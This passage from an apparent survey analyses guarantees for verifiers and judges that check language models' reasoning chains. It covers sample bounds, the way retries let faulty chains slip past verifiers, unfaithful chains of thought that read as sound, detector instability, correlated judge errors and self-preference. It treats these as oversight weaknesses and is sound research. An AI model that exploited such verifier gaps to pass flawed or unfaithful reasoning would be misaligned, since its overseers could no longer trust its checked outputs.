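The proof starts with a bad candidate, meaning one with an error rate of at least ε. Its chance of being right about one random chain is at most 1 − ε, so its chance of being right about all *m* is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is less than e^(−ε*m*). There are at most |*H*| bad candidates, so the chance that any of them survives is at most |*H*| × e^(−ε*m*). Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for *m* gives the formula. In the example, each bad candidate has at most a one in 100 billion chance of surviving, so the chance that any of a billion survives is at most 1%.

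Doubling the number of candidates adds only 69 examples. But a verifier with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, each of them a candidate, so the formula gives nearly 8 trillion labelled chains. Balcan and colleagues also prove a version for infinite sets of candidates, which replaces ln |*H*| with the VC dimension, a measure of the set's flexibility, but this is also large for large networks.

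The formula is more useful for choosing among finished verifiers, which is how Balcan and colleagues apply it to language models. If one of 1,000 prompts made a judge perfect, a developer would need about 1,150 labelled chains to choose a prompt. None of the judges in the earlier sections was close to perfect. Without that assumption, the number of examples grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε, and the constants in the proof give about 244,000 chains. The guarantee is also weaker, because it only puts the chosen prompt's error rate within ε of the best one's. If the best prompt is wrong about 30% of chains, the chosen one is guaranteed only to be wrong about no more than 31%.

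### Why retries break the guarantee

The guarantee applies to one chain from the original source. But in practice, when the verifier rejects a chain's fourth step, the answering model will often rewrite that step and resubmit the chain. False acceptances add up over many attempts, as with the 40 explanations in the last section. If the verifier accepts 5% of faulty chains and its errors are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 faulty attempts passes.

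A verifier with an overall error rate of 1% can still be likely to accept a faulty chain of reasoning after repeated attempts. If one chain in ten is faulty, a verifier that accepts every sound chain and a tenth of the faulty ones is right 99% of the time. Given twenty independent faulty attempts, it would have an 88% chance of accepting at least one.

The second problem is that revised chains come from a different distribution than the first drafts the verifier was trained on, because the model writes them using the verifier's feedback on where the last draft failed. The formula gives no error rate for these chains, so even the 5% figure may be too low for later attempts.

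Errors that cluster by problem do less damage. If a verifier accepts every chain on 5% of problems and never accepts a faulty chain on the rest, the chance of a faulty chain getting through stays at 5% no matter how many times the model retries.

### Never accepting a faulty chain

Balcan and colleagues build on this to define a stronger goal, trustable verification. On all but a small share ε of problems, the verifier must accept every correct chain and reject every faulty one, no matter who wrote it or how many attempts came before. The problems must still come from the same source as in training.

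This goal also requires a finite set of possible steps and a trusted solver that supplies every correct chain for each training problem, so each problem can have only a few correct chains. The learner can then make its own faulty examples by following a correct chain to some point and substituting each possible step that no correct chain takes there. Every faulty chain departs from the correct ones somewhere, so a verifier that rejects all these departures rejects every faulty chain for that problem. The same formula as before gives the number of training problems required, which is 2,533 for a billion candidates.

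These requirements suit puzzles and automatic solvers better than prose. If a step can be any 20 words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10⁸⁰ possible steps, which is finite but far too many to try. "Correct" also means only that the chain is on the solver's list. In the train example, the list might include the sum from case A but omit an equally good one that counts 20 minutes to 10:00 and then 65 more to 11:05. The verifier would then have to reject the second sum.

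Learning to verify in this strict sense can also be about as hard as learning to solve the problems. When each problem has one correct chain and there are few possible steps, anyone with such a verifier can solve the problem by trying every possible first step until one passes, then every possible second step, and so on.

### When there are too many correct chains to list

Many problems have too many correct solutions to list, so the learner might instead see one random correct chain for each training problem and no faulty ones. It can still avoid ever accepting a faulty chain by accepting a new chain only if every candidate verifier that fits the examples accepts it. The perfect verifier is always one of those candidates, and it rejects every faulty chain.

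The drawback is a large number of false alarms until the learner has seen enough examples, and in the worst case the number needed is proportional to the number of candidates. To prove this, Balcan and colleagues take a single problem and divide all its possible chains into as many groups as there are candidates. Each candidate rejects a different group and accepts all the others, and only one group is faulty. A correct chain in the training data shows only that its own group is not the faulty one. With a billion candidates and no more than 250 million examples, at least three quarters of the groups could still be faulty. Any verifier that accepts half of the correct chains must accept some chains from many of those groups, so it has at least a one in three chance of accepting a faulty chain.

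If the groups are the same size, a verifier that accepted every chain would be wrong about only one in a billion. That is why 2,533 examples are enough for the simple guarantee but 250 million are too few for this one.

Some sets of candidates are much easier to learn from. Suppose an unknown subset of 30 possible axioms is legitimate, and each candidate accepts chains that use only axioms from its own subset. There are 2³⁰ candidates, again about a billion. But the learner can list the axioms it has seen in correct chains and accept a chain only if all its axioms are on the list. It never accepts an illegitimate axiom, and the number of examples it needs grows with the number of axioms rather than the number of candidates.

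### A budget for false acceptances

In *Verify to Amplify*, their 2026 sequel, Balcan and colleagues drop the assumption that chains come from a fixed source. Chains arrive one at a time, and an opponent may choose them to fool the verifier. After each verdict, an expert reveals the first faulty step, if there is one, and the verifier learns from the correction. The guarantee is a limit on how many mistakes it will ever make. It makes a false acceptance if it passes the first faulty step, and a false alarm if it stops too early. (One sentence in the paper's introduction describes soundness errors as rejecting correct steps, but the abstract and the formal definitions have them the right way round.)

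If accepting a faulty step and raising a false alarm count as equally bad, the verifier can follow the majority of the candidates that have fitted every correction so far. Each time the majority is wrong, the correction rules out at least half of those candidates. A billion candidates can be halved at most 29 times before only the perfect one is left, so the verifier makes at most 29 mistakes, however many chains it sees. A verifier that must never accept a faulty step may make as many as 999,999,999 false alarms.

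Between these extremes, a developer can allow a fixed number *k* of false acceptances. For any set of candidates, the total number of mistakes need not exceed the largest *M* for which:

C(*M*, 0) + C(*M*, 1) + … + C(*M*, *k* + 1) ≤ |*H*|

where C(*M*, *i*) is again the number of ways to choose *i* items from *M*. For a billion candidates, the limits are as follows.

| False acceptances allowed | Limit on all mistakes |
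|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999,999 |
| 1 | 44,720 |
| 2 | 1,817 |
| 28 or more | 29 |

Allowing the first false acceptance can prevent even more false alarms than this. Suppose there are *n* candidates and each rejects a different single step. A verifier allowed no false acceptances may raise *n* − 1 false alarms before it identifies the bad step. A verifier allowed one can accept every step until it makes a mistake, which identifies the bad step without any false alarms.

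Whether to make this trade depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For these candidates, Balcan and colleagues show that the lowest total harm anyone can guarantee is that of one false acceptance or *n* − 1 false alarms, whichever is smaller. With 100 candidates, a developer should insist on perfect soundness only if accepting a bad step is worse than 99 false alarms. For some puzzles, such as ferrying items across a river under unknown rules, there is no trade to make, because a verifier that never accepts a bad move makes no more mistakes in total than the best verifier of any kind. For some other sets of candidates, no finite limit exists until the budget reaches a certain size.

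### Making a weak model reliable

A verifier can improve an unreliable answering model if there are limits on how often it accepts wrong steps and rejects correct ones. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each step right, provided the earlier steps are right. Its chance of getting all 13 steps of a chain right is 0.5¹³, or one in 8,192. If a perfect verifier checks each step and the model can try each one up to 15 times, the model fails to complete the chain on fewer than one in 1,000 problems.

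Balcan and colleagues prove a similar result for a learned verifier. They have the model and the verifier work through sample problems together while an expert corrects the verifier. They test each version of the verifier on fresh problems and keep one with low error rates. The finished system gives either a complete chain or "I don't know". With high probability, training produces a system whose chance of giving a faulty chain on a new problem is at most:

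ε × *M*ₛ / (*M*ₛ + *M*꜀)

*M*ₛ and *M*꜀ are the limits on false acceptances and false alarms, and ε is a target the developer chooses. The number of training problems needed grows roughly with (*M*ₛ + *M*꜀)/ε. If the limits are 1 and 99 and ε is 0.1, the system gives a faulty chain on at most 0.1% of problems. False alarms may affect up to another 9.9%, and can make the system answer "I don't know" unnecessarily. The system may also give up on problems that are too hard for the model.

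This guarantee still holds when the model retries, because the verifier's training included retries. It requires the expert to reject steps that are true but useless, since otherwise the system could accept a series of them and reach a dead end. The model may respond to the verifier's verdicts on the current problem but must not carry anything over to the next one, so the guarantee does not cover a model that trains against the verifier, as in the last section. The limit on total mistakes would still apply to such a model, but only while an expert kept correcting the verifier.

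A verifier trained on recordings of the model working with a perfect verifier, such as a human expert, can also perform worse than one trained on its own interactions with the model. The expert never rejects a good step, so the recordings never show how the model behaves after a false alarm. Balcan and colleagues construct a model that often proposes one particular bad step after a false alarm. The recordings probably don't include this step. Unless a verifier trained on them rejects a substantial share of good steps, its rate of false acceptances can exceed that of a verifier trained interactively by a factor that grows with the VC dimension of the candidate verifiers.

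### Verifiers written by hand

Some tasks don't need a learned verifier. In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the answering model. The verifier is a program hand-written for one task and proven sound. It sends the model queries about its answer over one or more rounds, then accepts or rejects the answer. For every question and every wrong answer, the chance that it accepts is at most a small number *s*, even if the model has access to the program's code and unlimited computing power.

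Amit and colleagues trained a small transformer to compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers and prove its answer. Suppose the model outputs 6 as the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, with −1 and 3 as the proof. A short program can check that 6 divides both 84 and 30, and that −1 × 84 + 3 × 30 = 6. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor is larger than 6. A wrong answer always fails at least one of the two checks, so *s* is 0.

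Other tasks need random questions, which leave a small chance of error. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) describes six families of tasks for language models in which *s* is below 2⁻²³, or about one in 8 million. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts to prove a false claim would succeed, with fresh random questions each time, is less than one in 400,000, compared with 64% for the learned verifier above. Training a model to satisfy such a verifier is also much safer, because the limit applies to every possible model, including one trained against the verifier.

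The model's own accuracy is guaranteed only on average. If it proves its answers to a share β of questions, at least a share β − *s* of its answers are right. It may fail on the other questions, but the verifier will almost certainly reject any wrong answer, so the user can tell which answers to trust.

The method needs an exact definition of the right answer and a way to prove to a program that an answer meets it. Such proofs exist in principle for a very wide range of computational problems, but no program defines the right answer to a question such as whether a lease permits subletting. Using a language model as the verifier loses the guarantee, even if the question-and-answer format is kept, because a language model near the limit of its ability may miss a flawed argument or reject a good one. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tries this arrangement and therefore claims only that the verifier's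 verdicts separate reliable answers from unreliable ones in tests.

### Guarantees from measured error rates

A third approach keeps the learned verifier but measures its error rates instead of deriving them from the number of candidates. Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues chose this approach in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) because they considered modern models too complex to get any guarantee from a realistic number of training examples.

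Their system classifies data such as images. A program called Merlin selects a small part of the image, and a classifier called Arthur must name the class from that part alone. Without a check, the two could develop a code. Suppose pictures of boats and pictures of islands contain sea and sky equally often. Merlin could show sea for every boat and sky for every island, and Arthur would always be right, although neither part distinguishes boats from islands. A third program, Morgana, therefore selects parts to mislead Arthur. Arthur can answer "don't know" and has no information about which program chose the part. If Arthur relied on the code, Morgana could show the sky in a picture of a boat, and Arthur would answer "island".

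The researchers use test data to measure how often Arthur is right when given Merlin's selections and how often Morgana fools Arthur. From these rates, they derive a minimum for how much information Merlin's selections carry about the class.

The derivation needs two further conditions, one of which concerns Morgana's strength. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this work, notes that finding the best possible Morgana is not feasible for complex data, so the guarantee depends on how good the actual Morgana is compared with Merlin. If Morgana is weak, a low rate of false acceptances proves little.

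The other condition concerns the data. Wäldchen and colleagues give an example with 14 images. In the first class, six images each show a different fish and one shows six fruits. In the second class, six images each show a different one of those fruits and one shows all six fish. If Merlin uses fish to signal the first class and fruit to signal the second, Arthur is right about 12 of the 14 images, and Morgana can fool him only on the other two. But each fish appears once in each class, so seeing a particular fish gives no information about the class. The researchers define a number that measures this imbalance, and the guarantee is useful only when the number is small.

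The same idea applies to a text verifier. With only one candidate, ln |*H*| is 0, and the first formula gives (1/0.01) × ln(1/0.01), or 461 chains. If a finished verifier correctly judges all 461 fresh, correctly labelled chains from one source, a developer can be 99% confident that its error rate on that source is below 1%, however large the network is. This guarantee covers only single chains from that source, so it fails under retries for the reasons given above.

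### What the guarantees assume

| Guarantee | What it covers | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | A new chain from the training source | Correct labels; a perfect candidate |
| Trustable | Any chain, on most problems from the training source | The same, plus all correct chains and a finite set of steps |
| Limit on mistakes | Any sequence of chains | A perfect candidate; a correct label after every verdict |
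| Improved weak model | New problems, including retries | The same during training, plus a fixed model with a fair chance at each step |
| Hand-written verifier | Every question and every model | An exact definition of the right answer; a valid proof of soundness |
| Merlin–Arthur | Data like the test set | Correct labels; a strong Morgana; balanced data |

The most important assumption is that the labels are correct, because these proofs treat a step as faulty only if labellers would mark it as faulty. If labellers always miss a certain kind of error, a verifier that learns from them will accept it too. The bound still holds, but it limits how often the verifier disagrees with the labellers, not how often it is wrong.

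Random mistakes in the labels cause a different problem. If 2% of 2,533 labels are wrong, the perfect verifier fails to match about 51 of them, so a learner that accepts only verifiers matching every label will discard it. The majority vote is even more fragile, since a single wrong correction can permanently eliminate the perfect verifier. Balcan and colleagues list noisy feedback as an open question, along with computing time, because their algorithms keep track of every surviving candidate verifier and may be too slow to run.

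None of these guarantees covers faithfulness, and even a perfect step verifier would accept case D. A model that proves its greatest common divisor is correct could have recalled the answer and worked out the proof afterwards. Merlin–Arthur classifiers come closest to guaranteeing faithfulness, because Arthur sees only the selected part of the image and must base the classification on it. But Merlin sees the whole image before selecting that part, and the guarantee does not cover how Merlin selects it.

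## Who checks the verifier?

The guarantees in the last section and the error rates in the sections before it depend on correct labels, which someone has to supply. This raises an old problem about experts. A person who cannot judge a claim can ask an expert, but then has to judge whether the expert is reliable.

In the 2025 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought treated them as a way to interpret a model. They advise against relying on a chain of thought without further checks, and one check they propose is a verifier model. A sceptic could object as follows:

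1. A reader who cannot check an explanation trusts it because a verifier approved it.
2. The verifier is a learned model, and nobody can tell from its weights how it reaches its verdicts.
3. Nobody should trust a model they do not understand unless something else has checked it.
4. If another learned model does the checking, the same objection applies to that model, and so on.

The strong conclusion is that the chain of checkers never ends, so no check is possible and the verifier's approval is worthless. The weak conclusion is that the chain can end, but any final check will miss some errors.

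The strong conclusion does not follow. A hospital can count the tumours a radiologist missed without knowing how the radiologist's brain works. Similarly, a developer can compare a verifier's verdicts with known right ones, and the calculation that required 461 labelled chains holds for any network, even an opaque one. The regress can therefore stop wherever somebody knows the right verdicts. The weak conclusion is harder to avoid, whether the check comes from human readers, changes that should not affect the verdict, a second verifier or formal logic.

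### How well do people judge a model's reasoning?

People usually supply the labels, but they make mistakes too. In earlier experiments, crowd workers judged entailment about as well as GPT-4 did, and people got worse at spotting a sneaky prover's errors as the prover's training went on.

In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested whether the format of an explanation affects how well people can check it. They had GPT-5 answer questions in school mathematics, general knowledge and logic in six formats, and kept only the questions it got right in all six. They planted one error in some of the explanations. Fifty people recruited in university classes looked for errors and later said which format they preferred.

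| Format | False alarms on sound explanations | Planted errors located | Preferred by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 12.5% | 60.0% | 6% |
| Plain step by step | 7.7% | 95.5% | 22% |
| One chain chosen by vote | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Plan, then solution | 19.2% | 57.1% | 26% |
| Series of smaller problems | 20.8% | 90.5% | 22% |
| General template, then solution | 17.4% | 52.2% | 14% |

With plain steps, people located nearly all the planted errors and raised few false alarms. They did much worse with the plan format, although it was the most popular. When asked which format best supported critical evaluation, they most often chose the series of smaller problems, which had the highest false-alarm rate. Developers should therefore test which format helps people check an explanation instead of asking people which one does.

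The differences between formats are uncertain. Each person judged one explanation per format in this task, so each row is based on at most 50 judgements, split between sound and damaged explanations. The lowest and highest false-alarm rates would be consistent with 2 false alarms in 26 judgements and 5 in 24. For general-knowledge questions, the researchers planted errors in only two of the formats, so the rates for locating errors cover different mixes of questions. The explanations averaged fewer than four steps, compared with about 154 for the competition solutions in an earlier section.

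People may not agree on whether some explanations support their answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used 1,000 entailment problems, each labeled by 100 people and drawn equally from problems with low, medium and high disagreement. On only 179 of them did at least 80 people choose the same label. A verifier's error rate on the rest depends heavily on the decision to treat the most common label as correct.

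People can therefore end the regress of verifiers checking verifiers when an explanation is short and about something they understand. But reading alone isn't enough to judge faithfulness, because cases A and D differ in faithfulness and have the same text.

### Changes that should not affect the verdict

Researchers can sometimes catch a verifier's mistake without knowing the right verdict. If someone rewords an explanation without changing how faithful it is, a faithfulness verifier should give the same verdict to both versions. If the verdicts differ, one of them must be wrong.

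In *SIFT*, Mohammad, Shammo and colleagues (2026) used this idea to test six detectors of unfaithful chains of thought. One was their own, also called SIFT, which reads how a model's activations change between layers and between steps. They reworded text, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, translated between English and Turkish, and changed the subject matter or the answering model. They also made changes that should reverse the verdict, because a detector that calls everything faithful would be perfectly stable.

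They report that every existing detector lost at least 0.15 AUROC (guessing scores 0.5) under changed conditions. They also report that over 80% of the instability came from random variation, which they measured by training each detector four times with different random starting points and data orders and counting how often the copies disagreed about the same chain.

| Detector | AUROC, usual conditions | New subject | New model | New language | Verdicts that changed | Share from random variation |
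|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions of planted cues | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 31.0% | 30% |
| Effects of edits | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 28.0% | 30% |
| Probe on activations | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 25.0% | 30% |
| Behaviour and activations | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 27.0% | 30% |
| Stability of attention | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 28.2% | 82% |
| SIFT | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 10.2% | 27% |

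The 80% figure is true of only one detector. For the other five, changed conditions caused 70% or more of the instability, which is the opposite of the paper's main conclusion. Random variation also accounts for exactly 30% of the instability in four detectors, which would be a surprising coincidence if the researchers had measured each one separately.

The loss of 0.15 applies to all five existing detectors only in the worst of the three conditions, the change of language. Averaged over all three, two of these detectors lost 0.12 and 0.13. SIFT lost 0.10 at worst.

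The paper's description of its data is misleading too. It mentions 14,996 traces and eight models, but the traces come from only two models. The eight models appear in a separate test of SIFT. Two of them, Claude 3 and GPT-4o, are available only through an API, so it is unclear how SIFT could have read their activations.

Mohammad and colleagues registered five predictions in advance and report that three failed:

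- They predicted that changed conditions would alter at least 25% of verdicts, after subtracting random variation. They give the result as 5.0% for the worst detector, but their own table has a figure of 21.7% for another. The prediction fails either way, though by much less.
- They predicted that SIFT would beat the best existing detector by at least 0.10 on a combined score. It scored 0.72 against 0.67, and the lead shrank to 0.01 when they averaged four copies of the existing detector.
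- They predicted that SIFT could keep its errors to 25% while judging at least 60% of chains. It managed this for only 50%.

The combined score has a further problem. Its formula is:

score = *κ* × 2(1 − *v*)*a* / ((1 − *v*) + *a*)

Here *κ* is the share of chains the detector judges, *v* is the share of verdicts that change when they should not, and *a* is the share that change when they should. For SIFT, *κ* = 0.49, *v* = 0.10 and *a* = 0.76, which gives about 0.40 instead of 0.72. That would put SIFT below all five other detectors.

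The paper's theorem is more solid than its measurements. It applies to detectors that run a fixed set of experiments on the answering model, such as deleting a step, and use only the model's responses. Let *R*(*M*) be the list of model *M*'s responses and *g* the rule that turns the list into a score. If a faithful model *F* and an unfaithful model *U* respond identically to every experiment, then *R*(*F*) = *R*(*U*), so *g*(*R*(*F*)) = *g*(*R*(*U*)), and the detector gives both models the same score. This extends the argument that text alone cannot distinguish case A from case D.

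Suppose the train question comes with a note giving the answer as no. One model ignores the note and does the sum, while another copies the note's answer but writes out the same sum. If a researcher deletes the note, both models may answer no, because the second can also do the sum. But if the researcher changes the note to "yes", the first model still answers no and the second answers yes. The theorem therefore rules out a detector only for models that the experiments it considers cannot tell apart. It does not establish how common such models are, and it does not cover detectors that read activations.

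Stability tests can expose a bad verifier without a set of correct verdicts to compare it against, which refutes the strong conclusion of the regress. But a verifier that makes the same mistake every time will pass them, which illustrates the weak conclusion.

### Would a second verifier help?

A developer could have two verifiers check each explanation and accept it only if both approve. How much this helps depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If they miss shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of faulty explanations, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is:

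*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two verifiers each miss 10% of faulty explanations, the fraction that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09*ρ*, where *ρ* is the correlation between their misses. Both miss 1% of faulty explanations if their misses are independent, 5.5% if the correlation is 0.5, and 10% if they always miss the same ones.

Measured correlations are well above zero. Kohli had nine judges from seven developers label the entailment problems described above, and the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into the number of independent votes that would be equally informative:

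9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

With this average correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent votes (1/0.391). A majority vote was right on 72.0% of the problems, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. All nine judges agreed on 319 problems and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Asking the judges to reason step by step before voting made their errors more alike.

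Ambiguous problems explain only some of this. On the 179 problems where people mostly agreed, the nine judges were still equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes. Human labels were more independent. Ten of them were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, although that estimate treats the annotators as interchangeable.

Models also share errors in other fields. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a vote cannot identify which one.

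*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because an event nobody could foresee makes everyone wrong in the same direction. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

Choosing verifiers from different developers may reduce shared errors, but it doesn't rule them out. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models share more errors if they have the same developer or architecture, but also if they are more accurate. In Kohli's panel, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar errors, and the next two most similar pairs also combined models from different developers.

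In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) measured how much this remedy helps. They had pairs drawn from 15 open models judge the same claims, and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its activations. With one type of classifier, the average error correlation was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Yet both models in a pair accepted a false claim 9.8% of the time within families and 8.9% across them. With another type of classifier, these rates were 8.4% and 8.9%, so mixing families did not help. The effect is small because the correlation affects only the second term of the formula, while a more accurate verifier reduces both terms.

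Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They show each model two claims, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. On three of the datasets, 8 to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false, and this test could prove that at least 2 to 11% were false.

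The test misses cases in which both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, since these look the same as cases in which both are right. Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without extra assumptions, no further analysis of unlabelled verdicts can tell the two apart, because swapping which claim is true would leave every verdict unchanged. This gives a precise form of the regress's weak conclusion for this kind of test. Models can expose some of each other's errors, but somebody has to know some of the right answers to find the rest.

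### Do judges favour their own work?

Developers may also use the same model to write an explanation and to judge it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) defines self-preference bias as the tendency of models to favour their own responses when they act as judges. This bias is easy to overestimate, because a model can approve its own mistake without favouring its own responses. For example, a model that treats 85 minutes as an hour and a half will approve that step whoever wrote it.

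*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures self-preference as how much more often a judge prefers its own wrong answer than it prefers an equally wrong answer from a model of similar ability. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family, even after researchers account for response quality.

Self-preference in LLM judges may depend more on knowing who wrote a response than on recognising its style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had judges score selections in a task with no right answers. Self-preference disappeared when the judges did not know who had made each selection. When selections were labelled, judges gave higher scores to those labelled as their own and lower scores to those labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them. The selections contained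 little writing style to recognise, so the result may not carry over to long explanations.

Hiding the author's identity from the verifier takes little effort and seems worth doing, but it doesn't help when the verifier and the author have learned the same falsehoods. Shared falsehoods are the larger problem because they lead the verifier to approve errors even when it has no bias toward the author.

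### Translating the explanation into logic

Formal logic offers a checker that is not a learned model. A solver is a program that determines whether one formula follows from others, and its programmers wrote its rules by hand. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *VeriCoT*, use a solver called Z3 to check explanations written in ordinary English. Their method handles each step as follows:

1. A language model translates the step into a logical formula. If it cannot do so after several attempts, the step fails as untranslatable.
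2. The solver compares the formula with everything established so far. The step fails if the formula contradicts this, and passes if the formula follows from it.
3. If neither is true, the language model proposes extra premises from the question, a source document or common sense, and translates them too. The step passes if it now follows, and otherwise fails as ungrounded.

A language model can then judge whether the premises are acceptable. An explanation passes if all its steps do.

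In the train example, the step "the train arrives at 11:05" follows only if both stations are in the same time zone. The method would have to state that assumption as a premise, where a reader can see it. In case C, the solver would reject the claim that 85 minutes is an hour and a half, given the premise that an hour has 60 minutes.

Feng and colleagues illustrate the method with Charlie, who was born in 2005 and qualifies for a benefit if under 21. One step says that Charlie is at most 18 in 2023. To support it, the language model adds the premise that a person's age is at most the current year minus the birth year. Feng and colleagues say that the solver would have found a contradiction if the step had said "at most 15", but this is wrong, because the premise sets only an upper limit of 18, and someone who is at most 15 is also at most 18. The solver would find that the step neither follows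 from the premises nor contradicts them, and the language model would then look for a premise to support it. To expose the mistake, that premise would have to be accurate and give a lower limit as well.

The researchers tested the method on logic puzzles (ProofWriter), biomedical questions (BioASQ) and tax law questions (SARA), with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the language model. The figures for failed explanations can be calculated from the other figures.

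| Dataset | Explanations that passed | Right answers among those that passed | Right answers among those that failed | Right answers overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 61% | 75.8% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 80% | 81.4% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 79% | 80.0% |

Passing the check is good evidence that an answer is right on the logic puzzles, but almost no evidence on the biomedical questions, where explanations that failed had right answers nearly as often. The method also rejected most explanations in law and biomedicine. Some of these must have had real gaps, but nobody labelled the steps, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The paper calls the share of right answers among passing explanations "precision", which readers could mistake for the share with sound reasoning.

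Most approvals depend on premises that the language model supplied. Without them, only 3.3% of explanations passed on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA, the tax-law set. A language model judge, which could itself be wrong, found 84% of the common-sense premises acceptable on SARA and 91 to 93% on the other two sets. If a SARA explanation needed four such premises and their faults were independent, the chance that all four were acceptable would be only about 50%.

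Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their method can prove that the translation follows from the premises, but not that the translation or the premises are right. The solver removes one source of error, but the result still depends on the translator and the judge of the premises, both of which are learned models. This is still progress, because checking that a formula matches a sentence, or that a premise is true, is usually a smaller task than checking a whole argument. The method does not address faithfulness, so case D would pass as easily as case A.

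When an explanation failed, the researchers also told the language model why and had it try again. The share of explanations that passed then rose by 8 to 15 percentage points, but the share of correct answers changed by less than 2 points on each dataset.

### When is checking easier than answering?

A check can be reliable even if the checker could not have found the answer. Factoring a large number can be very hard, for example, but proposed factors are easy to check by multiplying them. An explanation can make an answer easier to check by pointing to evidence that settles the question. If a model answers that a lease permits subletting and quotes the clause, a reader has to check little more than that clause. But if it answers that nothing in the lease permits subletting, the reader has to go through the whole lease, so checking the answer takes about as much work as finding it.

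Checking is also about as hard as answering when each step takes as much expertise as the question itself. A verifier no more capable than the answering model is then likely to miss the same errors. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) that a judge evaluating a model at least as capable as itself can at most halve the number of correct labels researchers need, however they correct for its bias.

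A verifier can still be useful if its error rates are known. It can estimate how many errors a collection contains even when its individual alarms are unreliable. The judge in an earlier example caught 92% of bad steps and flagged 10.4% of good ones. Suppose it flags 145 of 1,000 new steps, and let *b* be the unknown share of bad steps:

0.92*b* + 0.104(1 − *b*) = 0.145

This gives *b* ≈ 0.05, or about 50 bad steps, although only a third of the flagged steps are actually bad. The estimate assumes the judge's error rates stay the same on the new material. If the judge flags 12% of good steps there, the estimate should be 31 bad steps instead of 50.

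People can also use the verifier to choose which steps to check. In the same example, someone who reads the 145 flagged steps will see 46 of the 50 bad ones without reading the other 855. Gorbett and colleagues tested a similar use by training a classifier to rank claims that two models had both accepted. Between 31 and 48% of the top tenth were false, compared with 5 to 18% of claims picked at random. The ranking got much worse on kinds of claims the classifier had not trained on.

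People who read only the flagged steps will never see the errors the verifier misses. They also need to check a random sample of unflagged steps, and repeat the check whenever the answering model or the type of question changes.
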